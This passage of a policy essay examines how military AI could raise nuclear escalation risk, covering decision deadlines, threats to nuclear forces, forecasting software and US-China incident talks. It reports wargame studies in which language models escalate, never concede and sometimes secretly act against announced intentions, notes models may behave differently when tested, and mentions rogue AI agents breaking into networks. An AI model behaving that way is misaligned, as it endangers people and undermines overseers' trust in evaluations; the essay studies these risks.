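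The result depends on what the software speeds up. If it only helped countries protect their missiles, both would have 50 minutes, and if it only helped them attack, both would have 10. It might also speed up checking. If a country can check as much in 20 minutes with the software as in 40 without it, neither side has lost anything. Software could plausibly speed up sorting satellite images that much, but not telephoning the other capital. If a call takes 15 minutes to arrange, a leader who has 10 minutes instead of 20 cannot make it.

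A short deadline is most dangerous when a leader sees an advantage in striking first. Suppose he assigns a loss of 0 to peace, 60 to a war he starts, and 100 to a war that begins with an enemy attack. His expected loss from waiting is 100 times the probability of an enemy attack, so striking first looks better to him once he puts that probability above 60 percent. An opponent who deliberates less is more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the leader a reason to raise his estimate.

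Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer examined these risks for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025). They think the danger is greatest for countries that can launch nuclear weapons within minutes, such as Russia and the United States. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would take longer to launch. The Pentagon expects China to adopt launch on warning, which would narrow that difference.

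### Conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces

A nuclear force deters an attack because some of it would survive and strike back. Countries therefore put missiles on trucks and in submarines, where an enemy has trouble finding them. Software that finds these trucks and submarines could weaken the force without interfering with its command system, even if the weapons then used to attack them carried ordinary explosives.

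Larger nuclear forces are much harder to destroy completely. Suppose an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. It would destroy all 10 launchers in a small force about 35 percent of the time, but all 100 in a larger one less than once in 30,000 attempts. SIPRI research similarly suggests that large and varied arsenals will remain relatively secure in the near term, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable. According to the same research, worry about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up.

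A leader who fears losing his missiles has more reason to use them early. In the example above, if an enemy attack would also destroy his ability to retaliate, he might rate it as a loss of 150 instead of 100. Striking first would then look better to him once he put the chance of attack above 40 percent, rather than 60. His fear has this effect even if the enemy's software works badly, because he cannot test that software.

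A commander could also threaten a nuclear force without meaning to. Russia's Iskander system fires missiles with either conventional or nuclear warheads, and computer vision can identify the vehicle but not the type of warhead it carries. A Chinese captain using the submarine-recognition software that the PLA has requested might sink an American submarine that he believes is hunting his ships, and Washington might fear that China has begun to destroy the American nuclear deterrent.

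The war in Ukraine offers some evidence against the simplest version of this argument. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones to strike Russian bomber bases and a radar that warns of nuclear attack, and Russia has not responded with nuclear weapons. But the drones threatened only a small part of Russia's force, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with. Russia also put more emphasis on air attacks, including by drones, when it revised its conditions for nuclear use in 2024.

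AI can also help the side that is hiding. It could warn a missile crew when a satellite is about to pass overhead, or work out where decoys would be most convincing. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report from the Washington research centre CNAS, treats this balance between attack and defence as one of three main factors in the risk, along with the role people keep and how far an AI system becomes a single point of failure.

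### Software that forecasts an opponent's intentions

The PLA wants to use news and social media to forecast political tension, and those forecasts could reach a leader while he is deciding whether an attack is coming. The SIPRI study calls another country's resolve a mystery rather than a puzzle that more data can solve.

Leaders often say different things to different audiences. A president might threaten war on television to satisfy voters while his ambassador privately offers a compromise. Software with access only to the broadcast would report growing hostility. Military signals are ambiguous too. A bomber patrol meant as a warning can look like a rehearsal for an attack.

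An enemy can also fake the signals. A government planning a surprise attack could flood social media with posts from soldiers going home on leave, and a third country that wanted a war could plant reports of mobilisation. Fake posts cost almost nothing and moving an armoured division is expensive, so a careful analyst gives the division's movement more weight. Software that draws mainly on text will have far more evidence that is cheap to fake than evidence that isn't.

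Two forecasting systems could trigger each other's warnings. Suppose country A's software predicts trouble and A puts its forces on alert. Journalists report the alert, country B's software picks up the reports, and B raises its own alert. A's software then counts B's alert as confirmation of its first prediction, although neither government had planned an attack.

A forecast can have a good average score and still be unsafe to rely on. If an opponent behaves as usual on 49 days and attacks on the fiftieth, a program that always predicts "no change" is right 98 percent of the time but misses the attack.

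### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

In an experiment published in 2024, Rivera and colleagues tested how five LLMs handle a crisis by having them play the leaders of eight countries. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), each simulation began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack and ran for 14 simulated days, and the models chose from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Some escalated suddenly, even to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no predictable pattern. Unpredictable escalation is harder to correct than a steady bias, which a staff could learn to allow for.

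Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared LLMs with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) says of this study that the models were significantly more aggressive than the people. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, quoting wording that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and changed significantly with the scenario.

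Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran longer games, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. There were 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played once against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent an accident, and told only the player whose choice it had changed.

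| Level reached, as a share of games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alerts or demonstrations | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear strikes | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

These percentages are consistent with each model playing 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself. Gemini's 7 percent is then one deliberate case, and GPT-5.2's 14 percent is two cases in which an accident turned a less extreme choice into full nuclear war. The rate of tactical nuclear use may also be too high. Payne's scale ranks a threat of strategic strikes above a tactical strike, so a model that went straight to the threat would seem to count as having passed the tactical level, even if it never made a tactical strike.

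No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks.

The result most relevant to fast decisions is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it passed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of games and lost every game against the other models. With one, it passed the threshold in every game and won 75 percent. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a buyer who tested the model only without a deadline would have been misled about how it behaves under pressure.

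The games also showed how forecasts can fail. In one game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional attack on the last turn, but GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign instead.

#### Why a game may be a poor guide to a staff tool

In these games the model played the leader, whereas a staff tool summarises reports or drafts options for a person who decides. Payne's games also rewarded aggression. Every game had a winner, the prompts described one leader as tolerant of risk, and at least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that presses its advantage under those instructions may be playing the game well. People might do the same when nobody can die, but Payne had no human players for comparison.

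The results may also depend on language. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and its subtitle suggests asking in Japanese. The title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) raises another difficulty. If models respond differently when researchers are testing them, a good test score is weaker evidence of how they will advise a headquarters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends the testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons.

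The models' tendency to leave out concessions could still matter in a staff tool. If an LLM drafts five options for a president and all five increase the pressure, he may never consider a compromise, even though the decision is his. Researchers could test this by giving human staffs and LLMs the same crisis, asking each for a list of options, and counting how many would calm the situation.

### The case that better information calms a crisis

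Some Chinese and Western authors, including the Tsinghua University researchers who wrote about nuclear reconnaissance in 2018, think these tools could make war less likely, because leaders who know more have less reason to imagine the worst. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* adds that AI can process more data than people can, do it faster, and generate ideas without human bias or emotion. It also warns that interpreting an adversary's intentions requires human insight and empathy.

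Information could help the leader in the earlier example. Suppose he puts the chance of an attack at 65 percent, which is just enough for him to strike first. Satellite images then show the enemy's missile trucks still in their garages, which is four times more likely if no attack is coming than if one is. His estimate should fall to about 32 percent, so he waits.

Images of the trucks leaving may not help him at all. An enemy preparing to attack would move its trucks, but so would a frightened enemy trying to protect them. If both are equally likely to move them, the estimate should stay at 65 percent. More images would show exactly where the trucks went, but not why.

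His staff can also use the same images to aim weapons, as the Tsinghua researchers recognised. Better information is therefore most likely to calm a crisis when both sides have forces that could survive an attack even if the enemy knew where many of them were.

### What governments can do

Some measures need no agreement with an opponent. The SIPRI study suggests requiring approval from several people at critical points, checking information against several sources, and training users to challenge the software. CNAS wants the United States to set criteria for how and when people stay involved in nuclear-related processes. Governments can also make their missiles harder to find, because a leader who expects them to survive an attack can wait before responding.

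An agreement to decide more slowly would restore the 40 minutes in the first example. But it would be much harder to keep, because each country would gain by secretly breaking it and neither could see how fast the other's software was. A communication channel is easier to agree on, and it can help if leaders still have time to use it.

#### The US–China incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed such a channel since 2023. At a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The two presidents still issued their joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons that November. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until spring 2026, when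 Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, alarmed both governments.

The United States and China held their first formal AI dialogue under Trump in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, and China confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence". InfoCom, a Greek technology site, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

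Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to deal with accidents outside military headquarters. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, gave the example of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. He said both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents, then a shared threshold for passing the reports on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

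A bad recommendation from a military staff tool would be harder to report. The headquarters might not know the software was wrong, and explaining the mistake could reveal how the headquarters chooses targets. The channel could still be useful if a rogue AI agent got into a military network, because the government responsible could say it had not ordered an attack, though the other government might not believe it.

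#### What followed in November

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article doesn't mention the incident channel or an agreement on military AI.

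The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

Even if put in writing, this promise would do little to slow decisions. American officials say a person already approves every strike Maven supports, so the United States could keep the promise without changing anything. Two headquarters could also rush each other into war with a person approving every step. The word "major" leaves another gap, because a small action such as sinking one submarine could start a much larger conflict.

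Russia is not part of the US–China channel, but Xi proposed a crisis-communication mechanism for all three countries when he met Trump and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Kang in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*. It was the three countries' first summit, held nine months after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons. Their joint declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with it (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)).
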